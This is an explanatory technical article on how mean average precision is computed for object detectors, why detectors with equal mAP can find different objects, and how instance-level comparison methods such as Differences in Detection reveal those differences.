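# Why object detectors with the same mean average precision can fail on different objects, and how to find the differences

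## How is mean average precision computed?

An object detector is a model that locates and names the things in an image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers mostly compare detectors by a single number, mean average precision (mAP), which they compute over a set of test images. Roughly, a detector with a higher mAP finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes.

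Two detectors with the same mAP can fail on different objects because mAP does not record which objects a detector found. Going through the calculation step by step helps show how this happens, since it produces a full record of the individual objects halfway through.

### Ground truth and overlap

Human annotators have drawn a box around each object in the test images and given it a class. Each object annotated this way is called a ground-truth object, or instance. Researchers most often compare detectors on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset with 80 classes. Its usual validation set has 5,000 images and about 37,000 ground-truth objects. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) points out that a detector often outputs more than 100,000 boxes on those images, which is too many to check by eye.

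A detector almost never reproduces an annotator's box exactly. The standard measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

Here $B_p$ is the predicted box and $B_{gt}$ is the ground-truth box. The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If a copy of a 100-pixel-wide box slides sideways, its IoU with the original falls to 0.95 after less than 3 pixels and to 0.5 after about 33. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows quite large errors in position, while 0.95 requires almost the same box the annotator drew.

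### The matching rule

A detection counts as correct if the scoring procedure matches it to a ground-truth object. Papers describe this procedure in ways that contradict one another, so the safest reference is the official COCO evaluation code, written by Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015). The code handles one image, one class and one IoU threshold at a time:

1. It sorts the detections of that class by confidence, highest first, and keeps at most 100.
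2. Starting from the top, it compares each detection with the ground-truth objects of the same class that are still free, and picks the one with the highest IoU.
3. If that IoU is at or above the threshold, it pairs the two. The detection is a true positive and the object is no longer free. Otherwise the detection is a false positive.
4. Any object still free at the end is a miss, also known as a false negative.

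A second box on an object that already has a match is therefore a false positive, however well it fits. (COCO also has "crowd" regions, where one annotation covers a whole group. Detections that match these count neither for nor against the detector.)

*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) gives essentially this rule. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) also gives the match to the most confident detection when several overlap an object well enough. But *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a much-used paper on detection errors, gives it to the detection with the highest overlap. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) does the same and attributes the rule to the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, the benchmark that came before COCO, though that benchmark's organisers,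 Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describe assigning detections in order of decreasing confidence.

The two rules can give very different scores. Suppose an image contains one car and the detector outputs two boxes on it, one with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, the other with confidence 0.6 and IoU 0.8. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the COCO code matches the first box and counts the second as a duplicate, so the average precision (defined below) is 1. Under the highest-overlap rule, the first box becomes a false positive ranked above the only correct detection, and the average precision drops to 0.5. *TIDE* may just have worded its rule loosely. It later defines a duplicate as a detection of an object that a higher-scoring detection has already matched, which fits the COCO rule but contradicts its own earlier sentence.

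The COCO procedure is greedy and never revises a pairing, which can cause misses in crowded scenes. Suppose two people stand close together and the detector draws two boxes. The more confident box has an IoU of 0.77 with the person on the left and 0.71 with the person on the right, so it is matched to the person on the left. The other box has an IoU of 0.67 with the person on the left, who already has a match, and only 0.33 with the person on the right. At a threshold of 0.5, the code counts one false positive and one miss. Matching the more confident box to the person on the right and the other box to the person on the left would have detected both people.

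Some papers instead optimise the matching over all pairs at once. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes such an assignment for its average precision. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) builds a new metric on one, for models that outline objects pixel by pixel. Computing time then grows with the cube of the number of objects instead of the square. When comparing detectors object by object, it helps to know which rule produced the list of misses, because a few of the "missed" objects may have had a good box on them.

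### From matches to average precision

Once the code has labelled every detection as a true or false positive, it pools the detections of one class from all the images and sorts them by confidence again. It then walks down this list and updates two fractions at each step:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{\text{number of ground-truth objects}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the true and false positives so far. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector has found. Going down the list is the same as lowering the confidence a detection needs to count. Recall never falls as this happens, but precision can rise or fall.

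Suppose a test set has four cars and a detector outputs five detections. From most to least confident, they are correct, wrong, correct, correct and wrong.

| Rank | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far | Interpolated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | correct | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.75 |
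| 4 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column gives interpolated precision, which removes the zigzags. At a given recall, it is the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. In the third row, the value rises from 0.67 to 0.75 because precision reaches 0.75 in the next row, where the detector has found more of the cars.

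Average precision (AP) is the area under the interpolated curve. In the example, the curve is at 1 up to a recall of 0.25, then at 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. It is zero beyond that because the detector does not find the fourth car at any confidence. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625.

The COCO code approximates this area by averaging the interpolated precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1, which here gives 0.629. PASCAL VOC originally used 11 levels, which would give 0.614 here. Everingham and colleagues explain that its organisers switched to using every point on the curve in 2010 because the 11-point version was too crude to separate methods with low AP. The choice matters more when there are few correct detections. In an example from Padilla and colleagues with 15 objects and 24 detections, the same output has an AP of 26.84% with 11 points and 24.56% with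 all of them.

The order of detections with tied confidence can also change AP. In the same case, the two most confident detections both have a confidence of 95%, but only one is correct. Listing the incorrect one first would lower the all-point AP from about 24.6% to 22.3%. The COCO code keeps tied detections in the order it receives them.

### The averages and their variants

So far there is one AP for one class at one IoU threshold. COCO repeats the calculation, matching included, at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and for each of the 80 classes. The mean of all these values is mAP:

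$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{10K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{\tau \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathrm{AP}_{k,\tau}$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the IoU threshold. At any single threshold, a box that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one. Averaging over ten thresholds makes the score depend on how tightly the boxes fit. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.72 is eligible for a match at five of the thresholds and fails at the other five.

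Every class has the same weight in mAP, however many objects it contains, so small gains are hard to interpret. Theodoridis and colleagues ask what a half-point gain in mAP on COCO means. Under the formula, every class may have improved by half a point, or one of the 80 classes may have improved by 40 points while the rest stayed the same.

The names for these scores are inconsistent. COCO's documentation uses "AP" for what most people call mAP. AP50 and AP75 (or mAP@50 and mAP@75) are the scores at the single thresholds 0.50 and 0.75, and mAP@50:95 is the average over all ten thresholds. Two detectors can look equal on one of these scores and differ on another. On one dataset in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026), YOLO26s and RF-DETR-Nano score 0.5662 and 0.5630 at the 0.50 threshold, but 0.3109 and 0.2935 over the ten thresholds,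 which suggests that YOLO26s draws tighter boxes. Occasionally "mAP" means a different metric. *Observing Quietly, Assisting Precisely* (2026) uses the name, with COCO's ten thresholds, for the share of queries on which a model outputs exactly the right set of boxes. That score involves no confidence ranking or precision-recall curve.

COCO also reports AP separately by object size. Small objects cover less than 32² = 1,024 pixels, medium ones up to 96² = 9,216, and large ones more than that. About 41% of COCO's objects are small. To compute AP for small objects, the code ignores every ground-truth object of another size, along with the detections matched to it. An unmatched detection counts as a false positive only if its box is small.

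Average recall (AR) does not use precision. For each class and threshold, the code takes the recall at the end of the list, which is 0.75 in the example with four cars, and averages over classes and thresholds. It does this three times, with at most 1, 10 or 100 detections per image in each class. AR comes from work on "proposals", the candidate boxes that some detectors generate first and classify afterwards. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) showed that recall at an IoU of 0.5 predicted the finished detector's mAP poorly, but that recall averaged over IoUs from 0.5 to 1 predicted it well if the number of proposals stayed fixed. Both families of variants are routinely used. For example, *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people with mobility aids, reports AP and AR for all three sizes.

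### Why researchers use a single number

PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2012, made AP the standard measure for detection. Its organisers borrowed AP from text retrieval, which also involves judging ranked lists. They set the IoU threshold deliberately low, at 0.5, because annotators' boxes are imprecise. COCO followed in 2014 with a much larger collection. *Microsoft COCO*, by Lin, Maire and colleagues, reports 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images. COCO's scoring added the stricter thresholds. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports that COCO has become the default benchmark for real-time detectors as well.

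mAP is widely used for good reasons. Once the annotations exist, scoring another detector takes little work, and free software computes the score the same way for everyone. The score also covers every confidence threshold, so researchers can compare detectors before anyone has decided how serious a miss or a false alarm is. This is useful because the right threshold depends on the application. A pedestrian alarm needs a low threshold, while a photo-tagging program can use a high one. mAP also lets competitions rank their entries and pick a winner.

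AP penalises detectors that find only some views of an object. The VOC organisers noted that a method which finds only side views of cars will score badly however precise it is, because it has no precision at high recall. A method that finds only front views will also score badly, quite possibly by the same amount, so AP may not distinguish the two.

Dollár and Lin's COCO code records the information needed to tell those two methods apart, but doesn't use it to compute precision and recall. For each image, the matching step stores the identifier of the detection matched to each ground-truth object at each of the ten thresholds, or a zero if there was none. The next function computes precision and recall from the corresponding list for detections instead, reducing each entry to true or false before adding them up.

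Instance-level analysis keeps the identifiers. Every detector is tested on the same ground-truth objects, so an analyst can compare two detectors' lists and see whether both, only one, or neither found each object. In the example, the list shows that the detector missed the fourth car. A detector that missed the first car instead, with the same sequence of right and wrong detections, would also have an AP of 0.625.

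## How can two different detectors get the same score?

A detector's mAP leaves out which objects the detector found, the shape of its precision-recall curve, its separate results for each class and IoU threshold, and its confidence values. Two detectors can differ in any of these and still get the same mAP.

### Finding different objects

Suppose a test set contains 100 cars, 50 in front view and 50 in side view. Detector A finds 43 of the front views and 27 of the side views, while Detector B finds 27 of the front views and 43 of the side views. For simplicity, suppose also that every box exactly matches the annotator's and that neither detector outputs any false positives.

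| | Front view | Side view | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors find the car | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only A finds it | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Only B finds it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Neither finds it | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each detector finds 70 cars. The 20 cars that A finds and B misses are A's exclusive finds, and B has 20 of its own. The 10 cars in the last row are shared misses.

Both detectors have an AP of 0.70. Each outputs 70 correct detections and nothing else, so precision stays at 1 until the precision-recall curve ends at a recall of 0.70, and the area under the curve is 0.70 × 1. (With COCO's 101 recall levels, it comes to 0.703 for both.) The boxes are exact, so they pass all ten IoU thresholds, and both detectors also have the same AP50, AP75 and mAP. COCO's breakdown by object size would reveal the difference only if the side views differed in size from the front views.

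The difference could matter a lot for a camera at a junction, which mostly records crossing traffic from the side. A misses 23 of the 50 cars seen from the side, and B misses 7.

It is easier to see why the scores agree if AP is written as a sum over the correct detections. Using every point on the curve,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \hat{p}_i$$

where $n$ is the number of ground-truth objects in the class and $\hat{p}_i$ is the interpolated precision at rank $i$. For the earlier example with four cars, this gives (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.625, as before. To compute the sum, one needs only $n$ and the order of correct and wrong detections. If a detector found a different car at the same rank, every term would stay the same. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose which 70 of the 100 cars a detector finds, and they all give an AP of 0.70.

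### How much two detectors can disagree

Two detectors disagree on an object if one finds it and the other misses it. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their recalls, and let $b$ be the share of objects that both find. Their exclusive finds make up $r_1 - b$ and $r_2 - b$ of the objects, so the share they disagree on is

$$d = r_1 + r_2 - 2b$$

The overlap $b$ cannot be larger than the smaller of the two recalls. It also cannot be smaller than $r_1 + r_2 - 1$, because both sets of finds have to fit into the same test set, and it cannot be negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives

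$$|r_1 - r_2| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(r_1 + r_2,\; 2 - r_1 - r_2)$$

Two detectors that each have 70% recall on the same 100 cars can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 60 of them. They disagree on none if they find the same 70 cars, and on 60 if the second detector finds all 30 cars that the first missed but only 40 of the 70 that the first found. A and B disagree on 40 cars, two-thirds of the maximum.

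*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same bound for image classification. The paper compares people and neural networks at naming the object in an image, and measures agreement, the share of images on which two participants are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, agreement must lie between $|p_1 + p_2 - 1|$ and $1 - |p_1 - p_2|$. Subtracting these limits from 1 gives the bound above. The bound also applies to detection because each ground-truth object is either found or missed, but it doesn't account for false positives.

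The maximum possible disagreement between two detectors shrinks as they improve. If each finds 90% of the objects, they can disagree on at most 20% of them, but if each finds only half, they may find entirely different objects.

AP limits how much two detectors can disagree only through recall. Precision is never above 1, so a detector's AP for a class cannot exceed its recall. Two detectors with an AP of 0.70 must therefore each find at least 70% of the objects. Each misses at most 30%, so they disagree on at most 60%, whether or not they also output false positives. At an AP of 0.5 or below, the two detectors may find entirely different objects.

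Real scores are often low enough that two detectors with the same score could disagree on many objects. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 22 COCO object detectors that Oksuz and colleagues compared in 2020 had mean APs between 0.44 and 0.67. For a class with an AP of 0.67, two detectors could disagree on up to 66% of the objects. They probably disagree on far fewer, since they learn from the same training images, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

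### Different curves with the same area

A and B have identical precision-recall curves. Two detectors can also have very different curves that happen to enclose the same area.

Suppose detector C finds 50 of the 100 cars and outputs no false positives. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, so its AP is 0.5. Detector D finds all 100 cars but also outputs 100 wrong boxes. In its ranked list, wrong and correct boxes alternate, starting with a wrong one. Its precision is 0.5 at every correct detection, so its AP is also 0.5.

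The choice between C and D usually matters. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, gives the example of monitoring invasive species, where missing an animal is the worst error, so a detector like D is preferable. A detector like C suits programs that follow an object through a video, which need a reliable box to start from.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe three hypothetical detectors that all have an AP of 0.5 on one photograph containing four objects. The first finds half the objects and makes no false detections. The second finds all four but outputs a near-duplicate box for each. The third's precision falls as its recall rises, and its boxes fit loosely.

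They also found a milder version of this in real detectors. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, two widely used designs, both had an mAP of 39.8% on COCO's validation set, but RetinaNet output 486,108 boxes and Faster R-CNN only 127,039. RetinaNet also had a larger share of boxes with a confidence below 0.1 (57%, compared with 29% for Faster R-CNN).

RetinaNet's precision was generally the same as Faster R-CNN's or lower, but a few of its many low-confidence boxes were correct. These boxes extended its precision-recall curve to recall levels that Faster R-CNN did not reach. The effect was clearest for zebras, where the extra recall gave RetinaNet the higher AP, 0.899 compared with 0.880. A program that ignores low-confidence boxes would lose much of that advantage.

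### Gains and losses that cancel

mAP is an average over classes and IoU thresholds, so a detector can make up for a weakness in one place with a strength somewhere else.

The first reason is that mAP averages AP over ten IoU thresholds. Suppose detector E finds 90 of 100 cars, each with an IoU of 0.72, and detector F finds 45 of the 100 with exact boxes. Neither outputs any other boxes. E has an AP of 0.9 at the five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 and 0 at the five stricter ones, while F has an AP of 0.45 at all ten. Both therefore have an mAP of 0.45, although E finds twice as many cars.

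In Oksuz and colleagues' 2020 comparison, the detector ATSS and a version of Faster R-CNN both had an mAP of 39.4%. Faster R-CNN was ahead by 3.6 points at the 0.50 threshold and by 0.6 points at 0.75. Since the averages were equal, ATSS must have been ahead by about four points in total over the other eight thresholds. Most of that lead was probably at the strictest thresholds, because ATSS's boxes fitted better.

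Detectors can also tie at one threshold but differ at others. Three other detectors in the comparison had an AP50 of 63.7%, but their scores averaged over the ten thresholds were 41.3%, 42.7% and 43.9%.

Differences between classes can be even harder to spot. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN tied again in the 2020 comparison, at 39.8%. But for people, the class with the most objects in COCO, Oksuz and colleagues measured an AP of 51.1% for RetinaNet and 53.8% for Faster R-CNN. That 2.7-point gap changes an average over 80 classes by only 0.03 points, so rounding to one decimal place can hide it even if no other class offsets it.

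A rare class has the same weight in mAP as a common one. COCO's validation set has only nine toasters, so if a detector finds one more of them, with a tight box that ranks above all its false positives, its AP for toasters rises by at least 11 points. That raises mAP about four times as much as Faster R-CNN's advantage on people does.

### The values of the confidence scores

Within a class, AP depends on the order of the confidence scores but not on their values. Dividing every score by ten leaves AP unchanged, but a program that keeps only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 would then keep none.

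Ordinary detectors also use the confidence scale differently. For each class, Oksuz and colleagues found the confidence threshold that gave the best balance between misses, false positives and loose boxes. In the pair from 2018, the best thresholds ranged from 0.28 to 0.70 for RetinaNet and from 0.37 to 0.94 for Faster R-CNN, depending on the class. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which some video systems use, would be too high for every class with RetinaNet but about right for some classes with Faster R-CNN.

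AP also does not compare confidence scores between classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave et al., 2021) describes an extreme case in which a detector's confidence is above 0.5 for every banana and below 0.5 for every person. Its AP could be excellent, but applying a threshold of 0.5 to all its output would discard every person it detected.

A limit on the number of boxes can make the scores of different classes affect each other. The scoring procedure for LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, accepts at most 300 boxes per image across all classes. Detectors normally submit their 300 most confident boxes, but Dave and colleagues showed that a detector can score higher on LVIS by leaving out some of its more confident boxes.

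In their example, there are two classes, cats and dogs, and a limit of two boxes per image. The detector outputs two cat boxes with a confidence of 1.0 and one dog box with a confidence of 0.8. These confidences are accurate, so the cat boxes are certainly correct and the dog box is correct 80% of the time. Keeping the two cat boxes gives an AP of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, for a mean of 0.5. Keeping one cat box and the dog box gives an AP of 0.5 for cats and an expected AP of 0.8 for dogs, for a mean of 0.65. The second choice scores higher even though it replaces a correct cat box with a dog box that may be wrong.

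Dave and colleagues then tried this on a trained detector, a standard Mask R-CNN:

1. For each class, they kept the detector's 10,000 most confident boxes across the whole validation set and discarded the rest.
2. They applied the usual limit of 300 boxes per image to what remained.

The first step removed many boxes for common classes, such as people, and left room for rarer ones. Overall AP rose from 22.6% to 23.8% without any retraining or other change to the model. AP for rare classes rose from 12.6% to 15.5%, while AP for frequent classes slipped from 28.6% to 28.5%. According to the paper, the gain is about as large as that of a typical new method at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

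The limit on boxes per image had excluded correct detections of rare objects. Raising it to 10,000 increased AP to 26.1% overall and 19.8% for rare classes. On COCO, which has far fewer classes, allowing more than 100 boxes per image raised AP only from 37.4% to 37.5%.

They proposed AP-Fixed, which replaces the limit per image with a limit of 10,000 boxes per class over the whole dataset. This reversed at least one comparison. Class-aware sampling is a training method that first picks a class at random and then an image containing it. Under the original rule, a detector trained this way scored 0.8 points more than one trained on images picked uniformly at random, but under AP-Fixed it scored 1.3 points less. AP-Fixed also narrowed the gap between loss functions, the formulas that penalise errors during training. The best new one they tested beat the standard one by 2.4 points under the original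 rule but by only 0.8 under AP-Fixed.

AP-Fixed evaluates each class independently, so it still doesn't measure whether a confidence of 0.6 means the same for bananas as for people. Dave and colleagues suggested a second metric that does, AP-Pool, which ranks the detections of all classes in one list and computes a single curve. Adjusting the confidence scores of each class separately raised one detector's AP-Pool from 27.8% to 29.5%. AP-Pool gives every object equal weight, so common classes affect it most. Facebook's detection library, Detectron2, lets users raise the limit on boxes per image to compute both metrics.

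Some newer metrics use a fixed confidence threshold instead of a ranking. *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a model that outlines every instance of a named concept in an image, and its main metric, cgF1, is the product of two scores. One combines precision and recall for the outlines on images that contain the concept. The other measures how well the model recognizes whether the concept is present. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) computes cgF1 for SAM 3 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, so dividing all the confidence scores by ten would ruin the result. But a model that outlines objects well and is poor at recognizing whether a concept is present can still tie with a model that has the opposite problem.

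### Would a better metric solve the problem?

Much of this information could be kept by choosing a better metric. Oksuz and colleagues designed one, Localisation Recall Precision (LRP) error, with this in mind. It is an average error, so lower is better. For one class, with $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ misses above a chosen confidence threshold,

$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{1}{TP + FP + FN}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{TP}\frac{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_i}{1 - \tau} + FP + FN\right)$$

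Here $\mathrm{IoU}_i$ is the overlap between the $i$-th true positive and its object, and $\tau$ is the IoU threshold for a match, usually 0.5. Each false positive or miss adds 1. Each true positive adds between 0 and 1, from 0 for an exact box up to 1 for a box that barely passes the threshold. The result is 0 if the detector finds every object with an exact box and has no false positives, and 1 if it has no correct detections.

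LRP comes with three components, which separate the kinds of error that the total combines:

$$\mathrm{LRP}_{Loc} = \frac{1}{TP}\sum_{i=1}^{TP}(1 - \mathrm{IoU}_i)$$

$$\mathrm{LRP}_{FP} = 1 - \text{precision}, \qquad \mathrm{LRP}_{FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

The localisation component measures how loosely the correct boxes fit. The other two components are the share of detections that are wrong and the share of objects that the detector misses. The total is the sum of the three components, weighted by $TP/(1-\tau)$, $TP+FP$ and $TP+FN$ respectively, and then divided by $TP+FP+FN$.

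Computing LRP requires a confidence threshold. Optimal LRP is the lowest LRP that a detector reaches at any threshold, computed for each class and then averaged over classes. The calculation also gives the threshold at which each class reaches its minimum, which is how Oksuz and colleagues obtained the ranges for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Boxes below that threshold don't affect the score, so a long tail of low-confidence boxes like RetinaNet's doesn't improve it.

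For the four detectors A to D, the lowest LRP occurs when all their boxes count:

| Detector | AP | Optimal LRP | Localisation | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 cars, mostly front views | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B: 70 cars, mostly side views | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C: 50 cars, no false positives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D: 100 cars, 100 false positives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

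The components show how C and D differ, even though their totals are the same. Some other metrics with components do not show this difference. Panoptic quality, a metric for models that label every pixel, has separate parts for outline accuracy and recognition. But Oksuz and colleagues found that the recognition part was 0.67 for both kinds of detector, because it combines precision and recall.

In the three-detector illustration from 2018, optimal LRP is 0.5 for both the detector that finds half the objects and the one with near-duplicates, and 0.93 for the one with the sloping curve and loose boxes. Even if its boxes fitted perfectly, the last detector would score 0.66, still the worst of the three.

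The components are also informative for real detectors. For ATSS and Faster R-CNN, which tied at an mAP of 39.4%, they were:

| Detector | Optimal LRP | Localisation | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 68.6% | 15.4% | 30.3% | 46.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6% | 17.2% | 24.2% | 44.3% |

Faster R-CNN and ATSS tied on AP, but at their optimal LRP thresholds, Faster R-CNN had fewer false positives and misses, while ATSS drew tighter boxes. These differences are hard to work out from AP and average recall because each mixes several kinds of error. For instance, ATSS had 5.7 points higher average recall even though it missed more objects at those thresholds.

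A and B also have the same LRP and the same three components. LRP is calculated from the number of true positives, false positives and misses, plus an average over the matched boxes, so, like AP, it doesn't depend on which cars the detector found. Oksuz and colleagues also describe a version with adjustable weights, which can count a miss more than a false alarm, but it still weights every missed car equally. Measuring recall separately for each viewpoint would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that viewpoint mattered and label the cars by viewpoint.

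Even then, separate scores would not show how many cars only one detector finds. Theodoridis and colleagues criticise both mAP and the error analysis in TIDE for evaluating one model at a time, which does not show whether two models recognise the same objects. An exact copy of A would have an AP of 0.70 and an LRP of 0.30, just as A and B do. The copy would find the same cars as A, but 40 cars are found by only one of A and B. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare the two detectors' results for each car.

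## Which objects does each detector find?

Theodoridis and colleagues compare two detectors object by object with a method called Differences in Detection (DnD). They run the usual COCO matching for each detector, then check which ground-truth objects appear in both lists of matches. They presented the method in June 2026 at *How Do Vision Models Work?*, a CVPR workshop.

Two detectors' boxes around a car may differ by a few pixels, but both boxes match the same annotated car, so the analyst never has to decide whether they mark the same object.

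### The four sets

For one IoU threshold, the procedure is:

```
found_1, found_2, all_objects = empty sets

for each image and each class:
    objects = ground-truth objects of this class in this image
    add objects to all_objects
    run COCO matching on detector 1's boxes; add matched objects to found_1
    run COCO matching on detector 2's boxes; add matched objects to found_2

remove crowd regions from all three sets

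both    = found_1 ∩ found_2
only_1  = found_1 − found_2
only_2  = found_2 − found_1
neither = all_objects − (found_1 ∪ found_2)
```

Each object is in exactly one of the last four sets. The objects that only one detector found are in `only_1` and `only_2`, and those that both missed are in `neither`. For detectors A and B, the four sets contain 50, 20, 20 and 10 cars. The first detector missed the objects in `only_2` and `neither`.

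Dollár and Lin's COCO code already matches detections to objects, so listing the objects each detector finds takes only a few more lines of code, but some details of the output can cause mistakes. The code repeats the matching for each size range, and the comparison should use the range that covers all sizes, because the others flag objects outside their range as ignored. The code also moves ignored objects to the end of its lists, so matching objects across detectors by identifier is safer than by position. If a custom program numbers its detections from 0, the object matched to detection 0 will look like a miss, because the code also uses 0 for "no match".

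The share of objects in `both` or `only_1` is the first detector's recall, pooled over all classes. Common classes such as people therefore dominate the four counts unless the analyst counts each class separately.

Each exclusive find pairs a correct box from one detector with the other detector's failure on the same object. Theodoridis and colleagues mainly use these pairs to choose which objects to examine with heatmaps. They also suggest using `both` and `neither` to find the easy and hard objects in a dataset, and tracking which objects a model finds as it trains. For each missed object, they record the error type TIDE would assign it.

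Free software can do much of this. Voxel51's *Model Comparison Plugin* is a community add-on for FiftyOne, a program for viewing image datasets. It sorts objects into the same four groups, called hithit, hitmiss, misshit and missmiss. When both detectors found an object, it also marks whether the second detector's box fits better or worse than the first's. The user can filter the groups by class and zoom in on the boxes.

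### Two experiments on COCO

Theodoridis and colleagues first compared two versions of Mask R-CNN on COCO's validation set. The versions differed in their backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features for the rest to use. One used ConvNeXt-V2-B, a convolutional network, and the other used ViTDet-B, a transformer.

The ConvNeXt version had a slightly higher mAP and a much higher average recall. TIDE's error analysis was consistent with this, showing that fixing misses would help ViTDet more and removing false positives would help ConvNeXt more. These results could suggest that ConvNeXt found every object ViTDet found, plus others.

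In fact, each version had exclusive finds. ConvNeXt had many more, but ViTDet also found objects that ConvNeXt missed.

Recall could not have revealed this, because a gap in recall depends only on the difference between the two sets of exclusive finds:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \frac{|\text{only}_1| - |\text{only}_2|}{n}$$

On COCO's roughly 37,000 objects, a gap of 5 points would mean that one detector finds about 1,850 more objects than the other. The stronger detector could find everything the weaker one finds plus another 1,850 objects, or it could find 5,850 objects that the weaker one misses and miss 4,000 that the weaker one finds.

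The objects that only ViTDet found may be due partly to its design and partly to chance in training. Two training runs of the same model would also disagree on some objects, and the experiment did not include such a pair for comparison, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

The method only needs two sets of detections for the same ground-truth objects, so it can also measure how changing the images affects a single detector. In the second experiment, Theodoridis and colleagues ran one detector on the original COCO images and on copies with a medium amount of random noise. The detector was a Mask R-CNN with a FAN backbone, a design meant to cope well with degraded images.

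The detector still performed considerably worse on the noisy images, missing many objects that it had found in the clean ones. But it also found some objects that it had missed in the clean images. Theodoridis and colleagues did not expect this and do not explain it.

Borderline cases are probably part of the explanation. If an object is 100 pixels wide and its predicted box is the right size but 34 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.49 and the object counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5. If noise moves the box back by one pixel, the IoU rises to 0.504 and the object counts as found. Noise that shifts many boxes slightly should therefore create some finds as well as misses. One could test this by checking whether the newly found objects had boxes just under the threshold in the clean images, and whether the detector also finds the same objects under a different random noise pattern.

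Models that answer questions about images follow a similar pattern. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) counts the answers that change when images from the MMBench benchmark are corrupted. At low severity, an average of 1.79% of answers changed from right to wrong, and 1.05% changed from wrong to right. At high severity, the rates were 6.33% and 1.78%. Mild corruption therefore corrected answers more than half as often as it spoiled them, and most of the additional changes at high severity were from right to wrong. The comparison with detection is loose, because a model can guess the right answer to a question more easily than it can guess the right box.

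### How the thresholds change the sets

The four sets can change completely with the IoU threshold. Detectors E and F tie at an mAP of 0.45, with E drawing loose boxes (IoU 0.72) on 90 of 100 cars and F drawing exact boxes on 45. If F's 45 cars are all among E's 90, the sets are:

| IoU threshold | Both | Only E | Only F | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 55 |

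At the lower thresholds, F has no exclusive finds. At the higher ones, all the finds belong to F.

Under the COCO matching rule, raising the IoU threshold can remove objects from the set a detector finds but never add any (leaving aside crowd regions and exact ties). It can still create exclusive finds, because an object moves from `both` to `only_2` when the first detector's box stops qualifying and the second's still qualifies. Computing the sets at 0.5 and again at a stricter threshold such as 0.75 is therefore useful. If an object is an exclusive find only at 0.75, both detectors found it at 0.5, but one produced a more accurate box.

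The confidence threshold matters just as much, and the COCO matching has none. A box with a confidence of 0.02 can therefore count as finding an object if it is among the 100 most confident boxes for its class in that image. This favours detectors that output many low-confidence boxes, such as RetinaNet. A miss usually means that the detector had no adequate box for the object at any confidence. An object counted as found may still be missed in practice, because a real program would probably discard a box with such low confidence.

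With a high confidence threshold, every find is a box that a program would use, but some misses are objects that the detector located with confidence just below the threshold. Using the same threshold for both detectors can also mislead. If one detector's scores are generally lower, many of the objects that only the other seems to find will be ones that both located.

One solution is to set each detector's threshold so that both output the same number of false positives per image. If the detectors are already in use, their current thresholds are the obvious choice.

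The analyst can try several confidence thresholds without repeating the matching. COCO's greedy matching starts with the most confident boxes, so removing the least confident ones doesn't change how the others are matched. The analyst can store the confidence of the box matched to each object and count the object as found if that confidence is above the threshold. A new IoU threshold requires running the matching again, unless it is one of the ten that COCO already uses.

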